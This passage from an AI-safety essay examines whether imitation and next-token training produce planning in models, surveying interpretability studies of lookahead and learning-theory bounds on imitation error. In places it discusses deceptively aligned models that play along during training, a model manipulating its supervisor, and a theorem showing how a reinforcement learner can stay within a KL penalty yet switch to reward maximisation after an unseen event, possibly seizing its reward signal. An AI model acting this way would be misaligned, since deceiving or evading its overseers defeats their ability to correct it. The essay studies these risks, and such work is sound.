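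Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a small transformer while keeping the number of parameters constant. The transformer solved 54.7% of the puzzles with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. They had suspected that deeper networks could carry out more successive rounds of a search. The levelling off after sixteen layers doesn't refute this, because the layers in the deeper networks had to be narrower.

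A small transformer trained by behaviour cloning on Stockfish's chosen moves solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one trained on the value of every legal move. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position has one chosen move but about 30 legal ones. Ruth's records are like the chosen moves, because they contain the reply she sent but not her opinions of the replies she rejected.

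Strength also depends on the network's design. Ruoss and colleagues cite work by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, who adapted transformers of about the same size to chess, which made them play better with less computation. So the number of parameters needed to copy Stockfish to a given standard isn't fixed. Stockfish itself uses a small neural network to evaluate positions, so it isn't a pure example of a short program.

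One of the transformer's faults shows how approximating a planner's judgements can differ from planning. In a position where one move forced checkmate in three moves and another in five, it rated both as certain wins and took the slower one. On the next move it might switch to another winning line, because it evaluated each position separately, with no plan carried over from earlier moves. As a result, it sometimes failed to win games it could have won. Stockfish reports how many moves a forced checkmate will take, but the researchers had recorded every such position as a 100% chance of winning, so the training data gave the model no reason to prefer the quickest win. This fault does not settle whether such networks perform some search internally.

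### What it takes to copy a random policy

In chess, it is hard to separate the model size needed for planning from the size needed for knowledge of chess. *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) studies policies that contain no knowledge. Each policy reads a row of symbols from an alphabet of five and writes one symbol for each. A random table determines each output symbol from its position in the row, the previous output symbol, and a small window of the input.

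Rubin and Ringel call such policies myopic because they can see only part of their input. Xu and Hubinger use the word in an unrelated sense, for an agent that gives no weight to later consequences. How much of its input a policy sees doesn't determine whether it gives weight to those consequences, so a policy with a narrow window could still serve a distant goal. Some of the windows extend forwards, but only to later symbols of an input that is already complete.

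They trained a single-block transformer with 791,296 parameters to copy these tables, using log loss on every symbol. They stopped training once the transformer matched at least 99.9% of the policy's symbols while reading its own earlier output, so every copy reached the same accuracy and only the training time differed. The figures below are for rows of seven symbols.

| Input symbols that the policy reads | Entries in the table | Training steps to 99.9% agreement |
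|---|---|---|
| The current one | 155 | 500 or fewer |
| One before, the current one, one after | 3,275 | 2,500 |
| The current one and three after, with one rule for all positions | 4,525 | 12,500 |
| The current one and three after | 10,775 | 47,000 |
| Two before, the current one, one after | 13,775 | 37,000 |

With the narrowest window, rows of four, six and eight symbols also took at most 500 steps to learn. Recording a random choice among five symbols takes about 2.3 bits, so describing these tables takes from about 360 to 32,000 bits. Tables with longer descriptions mostly took longer to learn, but length doesn't fully explain the number of steps. The table with 4,525 entries is only 38% longer than the one with 3,275, but it took five times as many steps. It also requires the network to combine five symbols instead of four for most of its outputs, which may matter more than the number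 of entries.

These measurements show how long learning takes, but they don't give the size of the smallest network that could do the job. Training for 37,000 steps with 1,024 rows per step uses about 38 million rows. Only 78,125 different rows of seven symbols are possible, so most of them were repeats. The experiment therefore mainly measures how quickly a network can store a table.

Rubin and Ringel's other results are more informative about serial computation. In their main tasks, as in the shelf problem, the network has to combine each symbol in turn with the result so far. They trained the same transformer to copy 189 policies for rows of six symbols, including some that always reach the right final answer. Every copy matched its policy on all 15,625 possible rows. A single block is enough because the transformer writes a symbol at each step, and that symbol can carry the result so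 far to the next step.

Finding such a procedure without a demonstrator was much harder. When only a correct final symbol was rewarded, every reinforcement learning run with ordinary settings did no better than guessing on rows of eight. With an unusually strong incentive to vary its outputs, the same transformer passed 95% accuracy in five of eight runs on one task and three of eight on another. A small network can therefore easily copy a long chain of steps if its demonstrator writes them down.

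### What happens to rankings by program length

Under a simplicity prior, Krueger's unlimited planner saved about 10 bits by leaving out an instruction to look no more than 1,000 steps ahead. But a transformer needs more layers to look further ahead in a single pass. A network built like Lin and colleagues' version of UCB-VI needs two more layers for each additional step, so planning 1,000 steps ahead would take 2,008 layers. With 100 layers, it could plan 46 steps ahead. Its depth would limit its planning even if it stored no instruction to stop.

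That removes much of the unlimited planner's advantage, but the limit would come from the network instead of from Ruth. It could also change after training. If engineers later let the model write out long chains of reasoning, a planner that had stopped at 46 steps because the network had too few layers might be able to continue planning in that text. Nobody has shown that a planner learned within a single pass would carry over to written reasoning.

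Faithful simulations of people face the same shortage. Ruth may think for ten minutes about an awkward complaint, considering one option after another. Hebbar's call to a model of people is short, but the model would have to fit all of Ruth's thinking into the remaining layers. If it doesn't fit, the network has to learn shortcuts from the message to the probable reply, as the chess transformers did for Stockfish's evaluations. These shortcuts take more parameters than the procedure they replace, and they are likely to fail most often on the hard cases, where Ruth's thinking mattered most. A limit on depth therefore favours shallow approximations over both planners and true simulations. It still favours copying Ruth over a planner that looks further ahead than she does, because copying her takes fewer steps.

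A deceptive model has to both predict Ruth and reason about training. Carlsmith supposed that a network could take 10,000 steps in sequence and that deception would use ten of them. If a network has 100 layers and each performs one step, the same ten steps take up a tenth of its depth instead of a thousandth. The model could save layers by reasoning about training while it predicts Ruth, or by storing the conclusion that it should play along. But on Hubinger's account a deceptive model is short because it works things out when it runs, and this advantage shrinks as the model has to store more conclusions.

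Written reasoning relaxes the limit for all of these programs, because the model makes another pass through its layers for each token. It also lets engineers read part of the computation, although the words may not mean what they appear to. In Rubin and Ringel's tasks, a policy can swap the meanings of its intermediate symbols and still reach the right answer, as long as its later steps interpret them the same way. Imitation gives some protection against this, because log loss penalises every symbol that differs from the demonstrator's. Training that rewards only the final answer lets the network use its intermediate symbols in any way that produces that answer.

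## Does next-token training produce computation that looks ahead?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether myopic training, such as imitation by log loss, tends to produce a model whose internal computation is myopic. They debated this at length in the comments on Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training*, dated 9 July 2020 on LessWrong's *Myopia* page.

### The dispute over copying a far-sighted agent

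Ngo, an AI safety researcher, considers an agent whose training rewards it only for its next action. To teach such an agent anything useful, a supervisor must score each action by how well it is likely to turn out. Let $M(s,a)$ be the score for action $a$ in situation $s$. Ngo points out that ordinary, far-sighted training would favour exactly the same behaviour if it used the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

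where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a careful reply scores 5 and the best action after it scores 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for the reply is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. An agent that adds up its future rewards values the reply at 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5, which is the supervisor's score again. If planning helps the far-sighted agent to find good actions, it should help the myopically trained one just as much.

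Ngo also argues that myopic training doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its supervisor. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the predicted text contains persuasive propaganda for AI, it may sway the supervisor into giving the first paragraph a higher score. Hubinger replies that this can't happen in imitation, because the loss only measures how far the imitator's output is from what the demonstrator did, and nobody judges what that output would lead to.

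Another critic saw no significant difference between a far-sighted learner and a system trained myopically to copy one, and doubted that a definition of myopia was useful if it included the copy. Hubinger agreed that the two training set-ups were equivalent but said that the resulting models could still differ internally. A model that imitates the far-sighted learner will reproduce its odd habits, while a model that pursues the learner's goal directly will not. For example, if Ruth tries to satisfy customers but always ends her messages with a joke they dislike, a model that imitates her would keep the joke, while one that aimed directly at customer satisfaction would drop it.

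Ngo then asked what about myopic training would select for a model that tries to match the demonstrator over one that adopts the demonstrator's goal. Part of the answer is that log loss penalises the planner whenever it leaves out Ruth's joke. Where her habits and her goal lead to the same reply, log loss doesn't favour either model. One participant reported that he, Ngo and the other critic all thought an internally myopic model would have benefits, but didn't expect myopic training to produce one. Hubinger cared much more about whether the model's thinking was myopic than whether its training was, and thought non-myopic training could plausibly produce a myopic agent.

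They also used the term "myopic training" in different ways:

- The usual definition in reinforcement learning requires only that training give no weight to later rewards.
- A stricter definition also requires training to favour agents that don't cooperate with their own past copies. This excludes the superrational agents that Xu and Hubinger later described.
- A third definition requires that no person look at the model's output in order to score it.
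- One participant suggested defining the term by its benefits, so that training would count as myopic if small errors in the scores were unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome.

One participant pointed out that the definition based on people looking at outputs includes most deep reinforcement learning, such as training an agent on a video game's automatic score. It also includes methods that imitate by reinforcement learning, although these give weight to later rewards. The participants also disagreed about a supervisor who waits to see the outcome before scoring each action. Ngo thought this would restore the incentive for plans that mislead the supervisor over several steps.

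Log loss on Ruth's records gives no weight to later rewards and needs no human judge. It also gives copies of the network nothing to cooperate over, because the network's outputs don't change the records. Even so, a network trained this way could look ahead by preparing for its own later predictions, representing the plans of the person it predicts, or choosing outputs for their effects on the world. An imitator that chose outputs for their effects would carry the risks of an agent, whereas one that looked ahead only in the first two ways could still be a pure predictor.

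### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

In each pass through its layers, a transformer uses attention to read the hidden states (internal values) it computed in earlier passes. The pass that predicts the twentieth word of a reply can therefore use values computed at the fifth word. If a different calculation at the fifth word would improve the prediction of the twentieth, training pushes the weights towards it, even if it doesn't help predict the sixth.

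Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this precise by pretending that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient for the shared weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train the model to improve its current prediction, and the terms with $j > i$ train it to do work that helps a later one. A 64-token passage has 64 terms for current predictions and 2,016 for later ones, but the 2,016 together can matter less than the 64. In Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, the part of the gradient for current predictions was consistently larger than the part for later ones.

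Next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means that the next token the network receives always comes from the training text, whatever the network predicted. Training can therefore reward the network for computing something that will be useful later, but not for choosing a word because of its effects.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with later predictions, even though it doesn't help with the current one. For example, it might compute whether a parcel is late as soon as it reads the order number, although the customer's next word doesn't depend on that. With breadcrumbs, the computation that is best for the current prediction also happens to help with later ones. A network might detect that a customer is angry in order to predict the customer's next word,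 then use the same information to predict Ruth's reply.

To measure pre-caching, they define a myopic model as one whose weights $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

This holds the weights of all earlier passes fixed and asks whether different weights in the current pass would improve the current prediction. In a myopic model, none would. The myopia gap is the extra loss of the best myopic model compared with the best model of any kind:

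$$\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta)\;-\;\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta,\dots,\theta)$$

Wu and colleagues train one network normally and another in which gradients from later losses are blocked from reaching earlier passes. They prove that blocking these gradients produces a myopic model under certain conditions, including a convex loss, which real networks don't have.

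### What networks lose without pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards preparation. At each step $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a signal that is on with probability $p$. When the signal is off, it has to output $x_n$. When the signal is on, it has to output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

An easy method is to compute one sine per step in the first layer and add up the last ten in the second. The sine of $10x_n$ never helps with the output at step $n$, so myopic training doesn't reward computing it then. A myopically trained network has to compute all ten sines at once when the signal comes on.

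| How often the signal is on ($p$) | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Loss divided by $p$, ordinary training | Loss divided by $p$, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

With the signal always on, the myopic network scored 1.26, the same as a network that always answered zero, so it had learned nothing useful. The ordinary network did well even when nine in ten of the sines it computed were never used. Probes (here, linear regressions fitted to read information from hidden states) confirmed that the ordinary network was storing each sine in its first layer before it needed the value.

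Multiplication gave a less extreme result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2 small to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On problems with a seven-digit and a four-digit number, the ordinary network got 96% right and the myopic one 60%. They also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. The ordinary network improved, apparently because it used the passes over the zeros to calculate, but the myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

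Ordinary language needs much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but given the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model kept 1.93 nats (94%) of that reduction. Breadcrumbs therefore account for most of what the network gains from context. Preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one, since a model that could use the ordinary model's hidden states and focus only on the next token had a loss just 0.02 nats lower.

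A gap of 0.12 nats per token is still large enough to influence training. It adds up to about 11 bits over 64 tokens, and a training set contains millions of passages of that length. The gap may also be larger for longer texts, where there is more to prepare for.

Wu and colleagues then further trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each in both ways. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. These models had already been pretrained in the ordinary way, so some of the loss under myopic training may come from unlearning their old methods. But the trend suggests that large models do more preparation than small ones.

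### Rhymes, articles and code

The myopia gap measures how much preparation helps on average, but it doesn't identify what the network prepares. To find out, researchers look for an internal representation of a later word, change it, and see whether the text changes. In 2025, Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025). Claude's second line normally ended in "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, it ended in "a powerful habit". Before the experiment, they had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

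Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. A model counts as planning a later word if an internal feature promotes that word in advance, and suppressing the feature changes the next word, changes at least one word between the two, and removes the later word from the text. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, failed the test on the same couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but it improvised the rhyme, since the features for "habit" had an effect only just before that word.

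The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When asked to sort pairs of values by their second element, it wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to specify element 1 (the second, counting from zero). When the feature for "1" was suppressed, it closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. Nainani and colleagues compared this instruction-tuned model with the version trained only to predict text. That version also planned, though less effectively, so next-token training produced at least some of the planning.

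*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) separates two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that later word. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning.

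Researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. The two smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off its features for words like "accountant" made it less accurate on those cases. Amplifying the same features often corrected the mistake in models that had chosen the wrong article, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

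The results for couplets were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped in the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their normal rhymes. The words in between also changed, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original ones had. The models planned the rhyme in advance but did little to prepare the line for it.

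Finding a later word in a hidden state doesn't show that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model counting in twos has very predictable future output but doesn't need to plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read information about the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In all the other models, the replacement had almost no effect, because they kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between models is too large to be due to sampling.

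In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used another simple steering method to study rhyme and question answering. Ma and Rui report that this study also found that most open models up to about 30 billion parameters rely on the rhyme word itself.

In text that doesn't rhyme, the signal fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui's probes could predict the next few tokens, but at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similarly steep decline when models generate random samples. The samples became much more predictable from the hidden states as the model's output accumulated, so part of what looks like a plan may be the model continuing a pattern it has already begun.

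In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) find that how far ahead a model's computation looks depends on the task. They compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes from before an answer shared with codes from later in it. In tasks governed by local grammar, the connection was mostly with the next token, but it reached further in tasks that required it, such as finding a path through a graph. The hidden states also kept information about correct answers that the model didn't give. These are average statistical relationships, and they don't show that the model compared the alternatives before choosing.

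All these models are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Since Wu and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen, and Ma and Rui each find signs of preparation increasing with size, today's largest models may well plan further ahead.

### Plans that next-token training fails to teach

Teacher forcing can also prevent a network from learning a plan it could easily represent. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrate this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a map in which several separate paths lead out from a centre. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. A simple solution is to trace the path back from the goal and then write it in reverse.

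In training, the network is given the correct path up to the current step. It has to choose a path at the first step, but after that it only has to find the current point in the list and copy the point connected to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

With five equally likely paths, a network that has learned the cheat has a loss of only $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits, per problem, all of it on the first step. To reduce that loss, it has to learn the whole backward trace, but the later steps no longer provide a training signal for any part of it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the problem as too little training signal for the crucial early decision. Both a transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network, failed on new maps of the same kind they had trained on.

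Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success making the network predict the whole path without seeing the correct earlier steps. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently, but treats the partial success as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

Something similar could happen at the order desk. Suppose Ruth thinks hard about each refund request, then starts her reply with either "Happily" or "Unfortunately". Given that first word, the network can easily predict the rest of the reply. But if her decision takes many steps of reasoning that she never writes down, the network may learn only how often she uses each opening. It would then refuse refunds at the right rate but to the wrong customers. The network would imitate Ruth poorly, but it would not contain her planning or anyone else's.

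Researchers have started changing the training to produce more foresight. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) have a transformer pause at chosen points and feed its hidden states back into itself several times before it writes the next token. Training compares each step with a later token of the correct text, so the network has to predict several tokens ahead and can use those predictions to revise its next token. They compared this method with ordinary training and with a version that gives the network extra "pause" tokens but no targets further ahead.

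| Task | Ordinary training | With pause tokens | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Logical questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The pause tokens made no difference on the full-sized Sudoku, so room for extra computation wasn't enough by itself. Both methods barely improved the maze results. Training a model to predict several tokens at once may not do much alone, since Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found it made their models only modestly less short-sighted. Noci and colleagues' method gives a network more foresight, but its targets still come from fixed text, so it doesn't reward the network for influencing what happens next.

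### Does any of this planning aim at effects?

There is good evidence that networks prepare for their own later predictions. Wu and colleagues deliberately produced such preparation, and cutting the gradient that rewards it made language models slightly worse. The evidence that networks represent people's plans is less direct. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so an accurate predictor of poetry should represent the rhyme early too. But none of these studies tested whether Claude's representation of "rabbit" stood for a poet's intention or only for a likely word, and a network trained on text may not need to distinguish the two.

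Backward planning might seem to show that a model chooses outputs for what they lead to, since it writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. But a predictor that gave no weight to the future would do the same. The probability of the next word is a sum over the nouns $w$ that might follow:

$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,P(\text{an}\mid w)$$

If people in this context write "accountant" 80% of the time and "bookkeeper" 20%, the best prediction gives "an" a probability of 80%. The model has to account for the likely noun to predict the article well, so this kind of planning is compatible with myopia as Xu and Hubinger define it.

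A model that chose its predictions to improve its later accuracy would behave differently. If the text after "a bookkeeper" were easier to predict, such a model might raise the probability of "a" to 50% so that it would more often continue the easier text. During training, this would increase its loss by about 0.28 bits each time without making the later text any easier, because the next word comes from the record whatever the model predicts. Ordinary next-token training therefore discourages this kind of steering, unless the model steers only after training ends, as a deceptively aligned model would.

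To test for steering directly, engineers could let the order-desk network answer real customers and check whether its replies differ from Ruth's in ways that make the customers' next messages more predictable or serve some other end. The experiments on rhyme and grammar didn't test for such differences. They show that later words can shape earlier ones, which both a predictor and an agent would need.

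Other kinds of training could reward steering. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may put more pressure on it to plan, because its earlier words then affect how well it does later. Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes the goals behind scheming more likely, even if the training uses short episodes designed to induce long-term optimisation. A network that already plans its sentences would also have some of the computation that steering needs. In Gemma-2-2B, instruction tuning improved planning that was already there, and Hubinger and colleagues fear that reinforcement learning could likewise improve a predictor's ability to follow long-term plans.

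## What an imitator does in situations its data did not cover

No imitator copies its demonstrator perfectly. Krueger worries that the mistakes could be dangerous, while Cohen and Hutter doubt that an advanced imitator would make mistakes large enough to be dangerous. Learning theory can quantify the mistakes in familiar situations, but it guarantees much less about unfamiliar ones, especially once engineers further train the imitator to earn reward.

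### How the error shrinks with more records

An old concern is that an imitator's small mistakes compound. A car trained on a person's driving drifts slightly towards the kerb, where the person never went, so it has no example to follow and drifts further. In a task of $H$ steps worth up to one point each, one early slip could lose all the remaining points, so the usual upper bound on the points lost grew with $H^2$.

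Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that log loss can avoid much of this growth. Adding up the log losses for every word of a reply gives minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole reply. Training on log loss therefore looks for the policy that makes the complete records most probable, and the resulting guarantee covers complete records as well. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's expected shortfall in total reward is at most about

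$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of records. The formula leaves out a constant factor. The result depends on several conditions:

- The demonstrator is realizable, so one of the candidates is exactly the demonstrator's policy.
- Training finds the candidate with the lowest log loss.
- The same rule serves every step. If the model learned a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would itself grow with $H$.
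- The imitator works in the same environment that produced the records.

Ruth's replies vary even when the messages are alike, so her case needs the earlier bound on squared Hellinger distance. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that, on any scale of quality from 0 to 1, the imitator's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the unsquared distance.

Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to pick out Ruth's policy and that the company has 100,000 records. With 99% confidence, the squared distance is at most

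$$\frac{2\,(1000\ln 2+\ln 100)}{100{,}000}\approx 0.014$$

and the distance is at most 0.12. If 95% of Ruth's replies satisfy the customer, at least 83% of the network's will. To guarantee a gap of no more than one percentage point would take about 14 million records. If Ruth were perfectly consistent, the first formula would already give a gap of about 0.7 points from 100,000 records, before the constant factor.

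Foster and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the imitator's relative shortfall did not grow on longer tasks. They also considered letting an imitator act while the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches, which would give the drifting car examples of returning to the middle of the road. They prove that this cannot improve on log loss in general without further assumptions, although it can help in particular cases.

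All these guarantees are averages. With a squared distance of 0.014, the network's replies could have nothing in common with Ruth's on about one message in 143 if they matched hers on all the others. The mismatched replies could be to the messages that look least like her records. Under the guarantee, a garbled reply and a cunning one also count as equally far from what Ruth would have written.

### When the network cannot represent the demonstrator

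A network with a fixed number of layers may have no room for an exact copy of Ruth's thinking. She is then not realizable, and the guarantee no longer holds. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse the trained model can be than the best model the network could represent. They show that even if the best available model has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, log loss can select one whose squared distance is on the order of

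$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon^2 H)$$

where $H$ is now the length of the output in tokens. The errors can therefore grow with length after all.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose Ruth's replies are 1,000 tokens long and the network can represent only two policies. Policy A matches her exactly except on one message in 10,000, where it gives each token of her reply half the probability that she does. That adds 1,000 bits of loss on the rare message, or 0.1 bits per message on average. Policy B is slightly wrong about every token, which adds 0.09 bits per message. Training produces policy B because its loss is lower, even though its squared distance from Ruth is about 0.03, compared with 0.0002 for policy A.

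If policy A gave one of Ruth's actual replies zero probability, its loss would be infinite, and training would reject it however good it was otherwise. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, training with log loss can fail to learn anything useful even when a good model is available.

One alternative that Rohatgi and colleagues consider keeps the error within a constant factor of the best possible, but it requires optimisation that is impractical for large models. Another smooths the log loss and adds a form of cross-validation, which keeps the factor roughly proportional to $H$. This second method needs the demonstrator's probabilities at each step, which engineers can get when they copy another AI model but not when they copy Ruth. No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do substantially better than a factor of $H$. They also show that, even for a simple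 class of models, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the dependence on length, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography.

### A human policy with a low prior weight

A larger network might solve the problem of representing Ruth but create another. Yudkowsky is confident that nobody can train powerful systems by imitating human thoughts, because so much human thinking happens below the surface. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) calls this plausible but not obvious, and says that progress in language modelling has brought the chance that such imitation would be competitive closer to 50%.

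In the discussion that followed, one participant answered that imitation can produce powerful systems, but that in the limit it produces a powerful optimiser that works out how to imitate. Another replied that language models so far seemed to optimise because they copied people who optimise. This participant said it was much easier to get such a model to solve a problem by having it imitate a person solving it than by setting up a task where it had to find the solution to predict what a person would do.

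A third participant argued that even in a network big enough to contain something like a human brain, a simplicity prior would give very little weight to a brain-like policy, because a brain takes so many bits to describe. A capable reasoner could save some of those bits by inferring facts about brains from other facts about the world, such as their evolutionary history. The participant concluded that the prior would heavily favour agents that reason better than the training procedure over a direct copy of a human. They could not say at what point this should start to happen, but thought it plausible that existing language models had not reached it.

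One objection was that a program such as gradient descent is short but slow to run, so agents of this kind would have a much smaller advantage if running time matters more than length. The reply was that their extra reasoning might add little to the computation needed to simulate a brain. That reply depends on the network simulating a brain in detail, but a network with limited depth is more likely to store shortcuts. It can also learn many facts about people directly from pretraining text instead of inferring them from evolution.

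An ideal Bayesian imitator can predict well even if the true policy has a low prior weight, because it averages the predictions of all its candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have fitted well. If Ruth's true policy starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the average always gives her whole record at least $2^{-1000}$ times the probability that her true policy gives it. The imitator's total loss therefore exceeds the true policy's by at most 1,000 bits, however many records there are. However, harmful candidates also keep some weight if the records never contradict them.

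### Adding a clause about an unseen event

Cohen and colleagues use this fact to test the KL penalty as a safeguard. The penalty is meant to keep a reinforcement learner close to an imitator of trusted people. For an agent $\pi$ and an imitator $\xi$, the KL divergence is how many bits of evidence, on average, an observer would get from the agent's actions that they came from the agent instead of the imitator. The theorem concerns the total KL divergence over all the actions the agent will ever take.

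The imitator starts with a simplicity prior over all computable policies and has watched trusted people act for some time. The agent maximises a utility function $U$, such as the sum of its rewards. The theorem is about an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the start of the year 2030 for a network trained on earlier records.

The proof takes every candidate policy on the imitator's list and adds a clause to it: "after event $E$, maximise $U$". The extra length is

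$$D = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi(\text{history})) + d$$

where $K$ stands for description length. The first two terms specify the event and the utility function. The third specifies when to stop searching for a good policy, because the search needs a target $v$ slightly below the best achievable value. The search can compute values only up to an unknown factor, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, so the clause has to store the target multiplied by that factor. The constant $d$ covers the search routine and a few if-statements.

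Each candidate with the clause is at most $D$ bits longer than the original, so it starts with at least $2^{-D}$ times the original's weight. The two behave identically until $E$ happens. No amount of earlier data can tell them apart, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. At the moment $E$ first happens, the candidates with the clause therefore hold at least $2^{-D}$ of the total weight between them, and from then on they all follow the same near-optimal policy $\pi^*$. For any sequence of later actions $a$,

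$$\xi(a)\;\geq\;2^{-D}\,\pi^*(a)$$

and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_a \pi^*(a)\log_2\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\xi(a)}\;\leq\;D\ \text{bits}$$

The preprint gives the limit as $D/\log 2$. In nats, the proof gives $D\ln 2$, about half of $D/\ln 2$, so the printed limit is correct but looser than necessary.

Suppose, for illustration, that $D$ is 200 bits. An agent could copy the imitator until $E$ happens, which uses none of its allowance, and then maximise reward for the rest of its existence, using 200 bits in total. Over a million tokens, that averages 0.0002 bits per token. With an allowance of only 20 bits, the agent could still switch with probability one in ten when $E$ happens.

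The limit does not depend on Ruth's own character. She might never do anything like $\pi^*$, but the imitator's data does not include her behavior after $E$, so it can't rule that out. Training makes the imitator give high probability to what she does, but still leaves some probability for things she would never do. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a situation that arises once, an agent that is certain to take it there diverges from the imitator by about 10 bits, although its divergence from Ruth herself would be infinite.

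This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitation is safe. Someone who sampled actions from the imitator might see the switch about once in $2^{200}$ tries. The danger comes from reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that earns a high reward and makes that behaviour common.

Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. They also show that limiting total variation distance from the imitator would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed utility become more likely, even if the imitator perfectly copies the trusted person. A KL limit at least guarantees that anything impossible under the imitator stays impossible.

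### Why more records barely help

The number of records does not appear in the limit on $D$. More records help only by using up simple events, so that the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly over time than any computable function that goes to infinity.

The proof uses events that depend only on a count of time steps. After a million steps, step one billion is still new, and it takes very few symbols to describe. After a billion steps, the same is true of step $10^{100}$. However much data the company collects, a few more symbols can describe a step far beyond it.

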